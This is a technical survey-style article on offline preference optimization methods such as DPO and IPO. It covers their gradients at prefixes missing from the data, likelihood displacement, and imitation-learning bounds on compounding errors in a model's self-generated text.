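# Offline preference optimization and the errors a model makes on its own generated text

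## Preference pairs, prefixes and the claim to be tested

Offline preference optimization is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. These methods use a fixed set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which one a human or an AI judge preferred. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is closely related.

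These methods take little compute because the model generates no new text during training. When it is used, though, the model continues text it has just written, and that text can contain mistakes that appear nowhere in the fixed training set. Some researchers argue that offline training does little to reduce the errors that follow from such mistakes.

### Generation one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. The sampling program draws one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole response is a product:

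$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the state as the prefix $(x, y_{<t})$, which is the prompt plus everything produced so far, and the action as the next token. A response sampled from the model itself is called a rollout.

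Each new state is the previous prefix plus one token, so changing a token changes every later prefix. Two responses that first differ at token 40 share no prefix from then on, even if their next hundred words are identical. If a policy has a 1% chance of departing from a reference text at each token, only about 5% of its rollouts still match that text after 300 tokens. Most departures are harmless changes of wording, but some are mistakes, and the model has to continue from those too.

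### From demonstrations to preference losses

Training on preferences usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. SFT raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for each token of a demonstrated response, where the prefix $y_{<t}$ always comes from the demonstration. Even if the model would have written a different token 12, it learns to predict token 13 from the demonstrated one. When the model is used, it continues its own text instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, a concern that predates preference training.

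People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. To turn such judgements into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score $r^*(x, y)$ and ties the probability of a preference to the difference in scores:

$$p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

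The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other is $y_l$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The older route from here, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$ over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons. They then adjust the policy to maximize

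$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the SFT model. The reverse KL term is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. It grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ is important because it means the current policy writes new responses at each training step. The reward model scores these responses, including ones with mistakes that no human labeller saw, though its scores may be wrong.

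Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

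$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \quad \Delta_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$. Training lowers the loss by making $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$, but $y_w$ need not become more probable in absolute terms. The average is also now taken over responses in $\mathcal{D}$ instead of responses from $\pi_\theta$.

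Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, objected to a different feature of DPO. If one response wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with an infinite gap in scores, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move apart. The pull towards the reference policy then has no effect, whatever its nominal strength. Their alternative, IPO, sets a finite target for the gap. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

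$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\tau$ plays the part that $\beta$ plays in DPO. Take two possible responses, a reference policy that gives each 50%, and judges who always prefer the same one. DPO drives the winner to 100% for any setting. IPO stops at $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% for $\tau = 1$ and close to 50% when $\tau$ is large. That is a real difference in how far training pushes two responses apart, but the responses still come from $\mathcal{D}$.

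Both losses compare whole responses but act on single tokens. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each log-ratio splits into a sum with one term per token, and each term belongs to one prefix of a response in the dataset. *From r to Q* (2024) derives DPO as learning in a token-by-token decision process, in which the model's raw next-token scores estimate the reward that will follow from choosing each token at that prefix.

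### Offline is not the same as off-policy

Papers on the subject often conflate two distinctions. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset, and online if new responses are added and judged while the policy changes. Data are on-policy if the policy at the current training step generated them, and off-policy if they came from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues separate the two distinctions and organize their survey by the source of the text.

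All four combinations of online or offline training with on-policy or off-policy data exist. A developer who runs DPO on a public collection of other chatbots' answers trains offline on off-policy data. If a stronger model writes new answers throughout training and a judge compares them, the training is online but the data is off-policy. Sampling from the current policy at every step is online and on-policy.

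The remaining combination, which causes most of the confusion, is the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues outline. Developers sample two responses per prompt from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, collect preference labels, and then train on the pairs. Since the policy starts as a copy of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, these pairs are on-policy at step zero and become more off-policy as training changes the policy. Developers often prefer to reuse existing datasets, but the model that generated the responses may not be available. When it isn't, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which narrows the gap between the model's own outputs and the text it trains on.

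The choice of loss does not determine either distinction. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same IPO loss for online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses. They also varied the offline datasets and found that the most important factor was having at least one response in each pair from the SFT model. They interpret such data as being on-policy early in training and so allowing one solid step of improvement. They add that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly refreshed dataset is in effect an online one. Semi-online training falls between the two, with new responses generated from the current policy only periodically.

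Papers use the terms "offline", "off-policy" and "online" differently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "offline" only for responses that came with the dataset and "off-policy" for responses that the model generated just before training, even though pairs of the latter count as on-policy at step zero. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes the fixed data of ordinary DPO as both offline and off-policy, and notes that methods that collect a new batch after each model update are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

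### A slip in line three

Suppose the prompt is to calculate the cost of 7 boxes of 24 pens at 3 dollars a pen, plus 50 dollars for delivery. The preferred response in the dataset has four lines: there are 7 boxes of 24 pens; that makes 168 pens; 168 × 3 = 504; with delivery, 554. The dispreferred response wrongly uses 3 dollars as the price of a box and ends with 71.

After training, the model meets this prompt again and writes 514 in line three. In line four it correctly adds 50 to that wrong number and reports 564. A better line four would have checked and corrected the multiplication, but neither response contains the prefix with "514", so the pair doesn't show what to do after it. The error in line four is rollout-dependent, meaning that it appears only because the model is continuing its own text. When a model runs commands over many turns, the prefix also contains the results of its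 earlier mistaken commands.

The model made the slip itself, writing 514 instead of 504, after a prefix that ends with "168 × 3 =" and also appears in the preferred response. Training on the pair can therefore make the slip rarer, but it cannot directly teach recovery, meaning the return to a good answer after the slip.

Zhao and colleagues make the general claim that if important failures arise only on prefixes the model generated, offline preference optimization "may improve relative ranking among curated responses while leaving rollout-dependent errors largely ...". A table in their survey lists the method's common limitation as "limited direct correction on learner-generated states".

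The sentence is conditional and uses the word "may". It concerns the standard setting with a fixed dataset, and the survey treats online variants separately. Zhao and colleagues also write that the familiar criticisms of narrow off-policy training are often better explained by a mismatch with deployment than by any inherent inability of outside data to improve behaviour. They warn against inferring a method's robustness or generalization from the label they give it. Their survey is conceptual, and the passage rests on an argument about where training acts, not on measurements. For the underlying mismatch, they cite older work on sequence learning, such as DAgger, a method in which an expert supplies the correct action in states that the learner itself has reached.

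### A weak reading and a strong one

The survey's phrase "limited direct correction" fits the weak claim that offline preference optimization gives no direct training signal at prefixes missing from its data. Its phrase "largely untouched" is closer to the strong claim that the errors at those prefixes will persist after training.

The weak reading is about the loss function, so we can settle it mathematically. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a small example in an appendix, with three possible responses and data that compare only two of them. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies have the same loss. Theorems about coverage, meaning how much probability the data give to the responses a policy would produce, extend this kind of reasoning to guarantees for whole methods. Counting how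 often a model's own prefixes are missing from a real dataset is separate, empirical work that shows how much the weak reading matters in practice.

The strong reading follows from the weak one only if nothing else improves behaviour at the missing prefixes, which is far from obvious. The same weights compute the next-token probabilities at every prefix, so an update made at one prefix changes the model's behaviour at others, for better or worse. A model that learned from other pairs to check its multiplications might check this one too. Training might also make the slip so rare that recovery hardly matters. A fixed dataset can also contain slips followed by repairs, if someone includes them.

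Only experiments can settle the strong reading. The most direct experiments measure how often a model recovers from its own mistakes before and after offline training, or hold the labels fixed and vary the source of the prefix. Comparisons of overall quality are less direct. Tang and colleagues found on four datasets that online training generally beat offline training at the same KL distance from the SFT model. But they scored whole responses, so the result cannot show whether the offline models did worse at self-generated prefixes or elsewhere.

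Explanations for such gaps also conflict. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) links the weaker results of offline methods to the difference between the text a model trains on and the text it later generates. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that training on pairs sampled from the current policy is not always effective, and concludes that this difference is not the only factor and may not be the main one.

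The two readings also fail under different conditions. If an offline-trained model reliably corrected errors of a kind its data never contained, that would refute the strong reading, at least as a general rule, but not the weak one.

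## What the training loss does at prefixes missing from the data

Training changes a model's weights by following the derivative of the loss, so the weak reading comes down to which prefixes appear in that derivative. For DPO the calculation is short. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $h = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. The reference policy is frozen, so its probabilities drop out on differentiation, and the chain rule gives

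$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -c\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The weight $c$ starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Splitting each log-probability into its token terms gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -c\,\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

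The gradient includes only prefixes from the two responses. IPO's gradient has the same two sums but a different weight, $c = 1/\tau - 2h$, which becomes negative if the gap $h$ exceeds its target of $1/(2\tau)$.

DPO applies the same weight to every token in a response, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. If a rejected solution contains nine sound steps and one mistake, DPO pushes down the probability of all ten steps with the same weight.

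### Tokens that cancel

Some prefixes that do appear in the data also get no correction. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, train models to extract structured records from text, where the preferred and rejected outputs are often nearly identical. Until the first token where the two outputs differ, both sums contain the same token at the same prefix, so the terms cancel. If both answers to the pens problem open with "There are 7 boxes", the pair has no direct effect on the probability of those words, even if the model gave them low probability. After the first difference, a comma that appears in both answers follows a different prefix in each, so its terms need not cancel.

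The effect at the split is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for each logit. At a prefix that only the preferred response contains, a training step raises the logit of the token written there in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. At a prefix that only the rejected response contains, the signs are reversed. At the prefix where the responses diverge, the two contributions add up and the probabilities cancel. The total is $+c$ for the preferred token's logit, $-c$ for the rejected token's, and zero for every other token's, where $c$ is the constant of proportionality.

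### A policy with separate parameters for each prefix

Suppose the policy were a lookup table with separate logits for every prefix. The gradient at a prefix that appears in no pair would then be exactly zero, so the next-token probabilities there would stay at the reference policy's values however long training lasted. For such a policy, the weak reading is provably true, and the strong reading is also provably true for small problems. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes the corresponding point about whole responses: the DPO objective contains no explicit gradient that would raise the probability of a good response missing from the comparisons.

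A small example shows the harm of leaving prefixes out of the data. The first token of a response is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. The model then makes an error with probability 0.5 after A and 0.8 after B. Both responses in every training pair begin with A. Training cuts the error rate after A to 0.05.

| | Before training | After training | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures after A | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0 |
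| Failures after B | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.275 | 0.24 |

The failure rate more than halves, so a benchmark would show a large improvement. But further training on these pairs cannot take it below 0.24. The probability of B stays at 0.3 because the first token cancels in every pair, and the failure rate after B stays at 0.8 because B never appears as a prefix in the data. Training therefore raises the share of failures that come after B from 41% to 87%. An online method would sample B in about 30% of its rollouts and could get a judgement on each one.

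Zhao and colleagues separate how often the policy reaches a prefix from what it does there, the two quantities multiplied in each row. Even when the policy is a lookup table, training on a preference pair can change how often it reaches a prefix missing from the data, because the next-token probabilities at each prefix must sum to 1.

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the training pairs prefer A to C. If training raises A's logit by 1 and lowers C's by 1, the new probabilities are proportional to $0.1e$, $0.3$ and $0.6/e$, which gives about 0.34 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.28 for C. B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.38 although no pair includes B and its logit did not change. This happens because C started with much more probability than A, so lowering C's logit removed more weight than raising A's added. If any response that starts with B continues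 from a prefix missing from the data, the policy now reaches that prefix more often.

In this example the effect is temporary. Once the two logits have moved by 2 instead of 1, A has a probability of 0.66 and B is back down to 0.27. But the DPO loss doesn't require that outcome. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers data in which no preferred response ever appears as a dispreferred one. A sufficiently flexible policy can then minimize the loss by giving the dispreferred responses zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero, even if nearly all the probability goes to text outside the training set. Where training ends up depends on the path it takes. In a toy task from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), with four prompts and four responses to each, two of the four responses were left out of the data, and DPO failed to suppress some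 of the omitted ones. Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred response improved its behaviour.

### Bad prefixes inside rejected responses

The rejected responses in preference datasets contain many mistakes. Suppose the rejected answer to the pens problem matched the preferred one up to line three, where it had 514 instead of 504, and then ended with 564. Suppose also that each number is one token. At the prefix ending "168 × 3 =", the logit of 504 gets $+c$ and the logit of 514 gets $-c$, which helps by making the slip rarer. In the example with the table above, pairs that raised A's logit by 1 and lowered B's by 1 would cut the probability of B from 0.3 to about 0.055. Failures after B would then fall from 24% of all responses to 4.4%, even if the error rate after B stayed at 80%.

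At the prefix that already contains 514, only the rejected answer contributes to the gradient. The update lowers the probability of the continuation "with delivery, 564" and raises that of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. Nothing in the pair favors the alternative that goes back and fixes the multiplication. If the model's next most likely continuation is a differently worded sentence that also ends in 564, that sentence's probability rises most. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes related work by Ren and Sutherland, who call this the squeezing effect, in which the downward push on rejected responses dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely at each position.

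DPO can also make a model less likely to correct its own errors. A rejected answer may contain an error followed by a correction, but lose the comparison because it rambles. Since DPO gives every token in the answer the same weight, it lowers the probability of the correction along with that of the rambling.

A pair that would teach recovery has to split after the mistake. Both responses would share the text through 514, and then one would correct the multiplication while the other would add 50 to the wrong number. All terms up to 514 cancel, so the pair neither encourages nor discourages the slip, and the first token of the correction gets $+c$ at the prefix where the model has to recover. Methods that use step-level pairs rely on this construction. A dataset would need both types of pair to also make the slip rarer, and someone would have to know which bad prefixes the model is likely to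 produce.

### What changes when the parameters are shared

No language model is a lookup table. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats the table as a special case with one parameter for each combination of state and action, and notes that real models have far fewer parameters than that. An update for one prefix therefore has side effects at others. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of token $a$ at any prefix $s$ is approximately

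$$\delta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \approx \eta\, c\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This dot product is zero in a tabular model whenever $s$ is absent from the pair, but in a network it is usually nonzero and can have either sign. The gradient shows that the loss contains no term for $s$, but we can't infer the size or direction of the side effect from this.

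The pens problem shows why the direction of the effect is hard to guess. The preferred answer contains 554 after a line that ends in 504. If the model has written 514 instead, training on that pair might make it more likely to write 554, which happens to be correct. Training might equally make it more likely to add 50 to the number above, which produces 564 and preserves the mistake.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the side effect is exactly right. It has no prompt and three responses, each described by two features: $\phi(y_1) = [1, 0]$, $\phi(y_2) = [\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and $\phi(y_3) = [0, 1]$. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(w \cdot \phi(y))$. It starts from $w = [1, 1]$, so each response has a probability of one third. True rewards are also linear in the features, with weights $[1, 10]$, which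 gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the best response, $y_3$, never appears.

About 99% of the comparisons favour $y_2$. Training on them moves $w$ along $\phi(y_2) - \phi(y_1) = [-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$. Once $w$ has reached $[0, 2]$, the probabilities are about 0.09 for $y_1$, 0.24 for $y_2$ and 0.67 for $y_3$. DPO has found the best response from comparisons that never included it, and the response that won nearly all the comparisons has become less likely. (The paper prints the reward weights as $[10, 1]$, but that order would make $y_1$ the best response and training would then lower $y_3$. The conclusion that Song and colleagues draw needs the weights the other way round.)

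The example works because the rewards really are linear in the features. Suppose $y_3$ were a terrible response, while $y_1$ and $y_2$ kept the same rewards. The comparisons would not change, so it would be impossible to tell from the dataset that $y_3$ was bad. The gradient would also be the same, and DPO would still move most of the probability to $y_3$.

Song and colleagues found both outcomes in simulations. They first gave 100 responses 16 shared features and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. During training, the probability of the preferred responses fell, while the probability of the best response, which was among the missing 50, rose. An online method with a learned reward produced the same changes. They then removed the features, so that each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and again compared only half of the responses. The average probability of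 the missing responses rose, although their rewards were random. When each response has its own parameter, the logits of the missing responses never change, so their probabilities all grow or shrink by the same factor.

These results are strong evidence that an error won't necessarily persist just because training gives no direct signal about it. They are weaker evidence about recovery, because Song and colleagues treat each response as a single action, so their unseen best answer is an alternative response to the same prompt. To recover after writing 514, a model needs to behave well at a prefix it can only reach by making a mistake.

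### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The fall of $y_2$ from 0.33 to 0.24 is a case of likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning.

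A lookup table trained on a single pair cannot show displacement, because each term in the gradient either cancels out or raises the probability of a preferred token at its own prefix. Yet Razin and colleagues produced displacement in three language models by training on a single prompt with one preferred token and one rejected token. The prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. In every run, the probability of the preferred token fell at some point during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Training with IPO gave similar results.

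Their explanation has the same form as Song and colleagues' example. A language model turns each prefix into a hidden vector and compares it with a stored output vector for every token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between their output vectors, and the tokens whose output vectors align best with that difference gain the most. Because "No" and "Never" have similar output vectors, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may point towards "Yes".

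For longer responses, Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each prefix has its own trainable hidden vector but all prefixes share the output vectors. This model is between a lookup table and a real network. A prefix missing from the data gets no gradient on its hidden vector, but its next-token scores still change because the output vectors change. The size of the change depends on how closely its hidden vector aligns with those of the training prefixes. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, more than 99% of the alignments between hidden vectors from different responses were positive. In the simplified model, raising or lowering a token's score at one prefix would therefore mostly move its score in the same direction at other prefixes, whether or not the token is a good choice there.

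From this theory they derive a score for how similar two responses look to the model:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along each response. To test it, they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling or high scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more the preferred responses lost, and in low-scoring groups the preferred responses gained. Counting how many tokens differ between the two responses did not predict displacement.

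The most worrying result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, used a judge model to mark which answers were refusals, and trained with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so those pairs contained no example of the behaviour that training was meant to prevent. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The model had written the answers itself just before training, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the harm. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, and did so more than adding a supervised term for the preferred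 answers.

Here, offline training made behaviour outside the data worse than leaving it alone would have. It is unclear how common this is. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests displacement is often benign there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and offers the plausible reason that only a few responses to such problems are correct. If a correct solution loses probability, most of the text that could gain it is wrong.

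Researchers disagree about the cause of displacement. *From r to Q* argues that it should be expected when developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses. The log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference, averaged over text from the reference policy, equals minus a KL divergence, so it becomes negative once the two policies differ. If the reference policy generates text like the preferred responses, those responses must on average lose probability. In the paper's summarization experiment, the probability of the preferred responses fell when training followed such fine-tuning and stayed above its starting level otherwise. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy more realistically produces both the preferred and the rejected responses. Razin and colleagues found displacement in models trained without any initial fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning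 cannot be the whole explanation.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the loss of probability in preferred responses to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse and lower that of the whole response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihood of preferred responses falls on test data as well as on the training pairs. The decline may also be hard to reverse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe falls for a substantial share of 92,900 preferred summaries after a single pass through the data, and the histograms shift further with more passes. A modified loss called SquaredPO kept the falls smaller.

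Displacement also occurs in online training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies GRPO in models that can call a search tool. GRPO is an online method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores them against each other. The likelihood of correct responses often fell in these models, especially when incorrect responses had low probability and hidden vectors similar to those of the correct ones. Fresh samples do not stop updates from interfering with each other, but they can expose the damage in later training steps, because text that has gained probability is more likely to appear in the next batch.

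A model's behavior after a slip deep inside a long answer also depends on how much preference training changes the policy at that depth. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of a DPO-trained model with those of its reference model at each position in a response. The two differed most over the first tokens and much less later on. After a late slip, the DPO-trained model may therefore continue much as the reference model would. However, late tokens are usually easier to predict from the preceding text, so two models could give similar probabilities there without either being good at recovery.

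## Theorems on coverage and compounding error

The gradient shows where training acts on a model, but not how much error can build up over a long response once the model reaches a prefix missing from its training data. The oldest theorems on this come from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. A car trained on recordings of a careful driver has no examples of recovering from the edge of the road, so a small drift can end in a crash. SFT is imitation learning on text, so the theorems apply almost directly. For preference training they are only a guide, because a label on a pair of responses contains less information than an expert's choice of the next token.

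### One error per hundred steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from offline imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. At the states that the expert visits, the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

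$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The learner stays on the expert's path until it first disagrees with the expert, and its error rate on that path is $\epsilon$. After that, the demonstrations give no information about its behaviour, so the bound uses the maximum loss for every remaining step. The first disagreement can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can increase the total loss by as much as $T$.

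With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 100. That is the most any policy can lose, so it guarantees nothing. A bound can of course be far too gloomy, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the quadratic growth is real. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, with error rate $\epsilon$ when the previous item is correct. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes is

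$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For the same numbers, this gives 28.7 mistakes instead of 1. The formula fits a yes-or-no sequence in which one wrong output makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels the first.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert supplies the right action for every state it reached. DAgger adds these states and actions to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In the pens problem, the expert would see "168 × 3 = 514" and write the correction that should follow.

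For a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at the states it visits itself, Ross and colleagues prove a linear bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert playing every step, then hands the steps to the learner one at a time, starting from the first. Each of the $T$ handovers adds at most $u$ times the probability that the learner and the expert disagree. $u$ is small if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins the episode, and then the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

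| Result | States at which the error rate is 1% | Extra cost or mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kääriäinen's example | Those with correct previous output | 28.7 |
| Quadratic bound | The expert's | At most 100 |
| Linear bound, $u = 1$ | The learner's own | At most 1 |
| Linear bound, $u = 10$ | The learner's own | At most 10 |

The table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because a 1% error rate is harder to achieve on the learner's own messy states than on the expert's tidy ones. DAgger's guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the states DAgger has collected after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. That error is large if no available policy does well on both kinds of states.

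### When demonstrations alone are enough

For years researchers took these bounds to mean that offline imitation was fundamentally worse over long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this does not follow. They study the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, and the learner picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. Suppose also that the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. With $n$ demonstrations, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

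$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The length of the episode does not appear. For a million policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 1.4% of $R$, whether the episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

In the proof, the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same on the learner's own rollouts as on the expert's recordings. The log loss bounds that chance over the whole episode. The learner loses at most $R$ in an episode with a departure and nothing in any other.

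This argument allows the worst possible behaviour at states missing from the data and relies on the learner hardly ever reaching them, so it does not involve recovery. This is one way the strong reading can fail in practice.

The quadratic bound remains true because it takes the error per step as given. With independent errors of 1% per step, 63% of 100-step episodes contain a departure, and Foster and colleagues' argument then permits a loss of up to 63% of $R$. They also show that, with log loss and the right conditions, the chance of a departure anywhere in the episode does not grow with its length, which means the average error per step has to fall as episodes get longer.

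Language models meet one of the conditions because the same weights produce every token, so the set of policies need not grow with the length of the text. If each step had a separate policy, the set would grow, and the quadratic dependence would return for tasks with a reward at every step. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no online method can beat the offline rate for every set of policies, even in tasks where mistakes are easy to repair.

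Other conditions fit language less well. People phrase the same answer in many ways, so the expert is not deterministic. For such experts, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the length, both online and offline. In addition, probably no setting of a model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at 1% of steps, the general bound for simple imitation again includes a term of $R \times T \times 0.01$. With 100 steps and a reward of up to 1 at each step, that term is 100.

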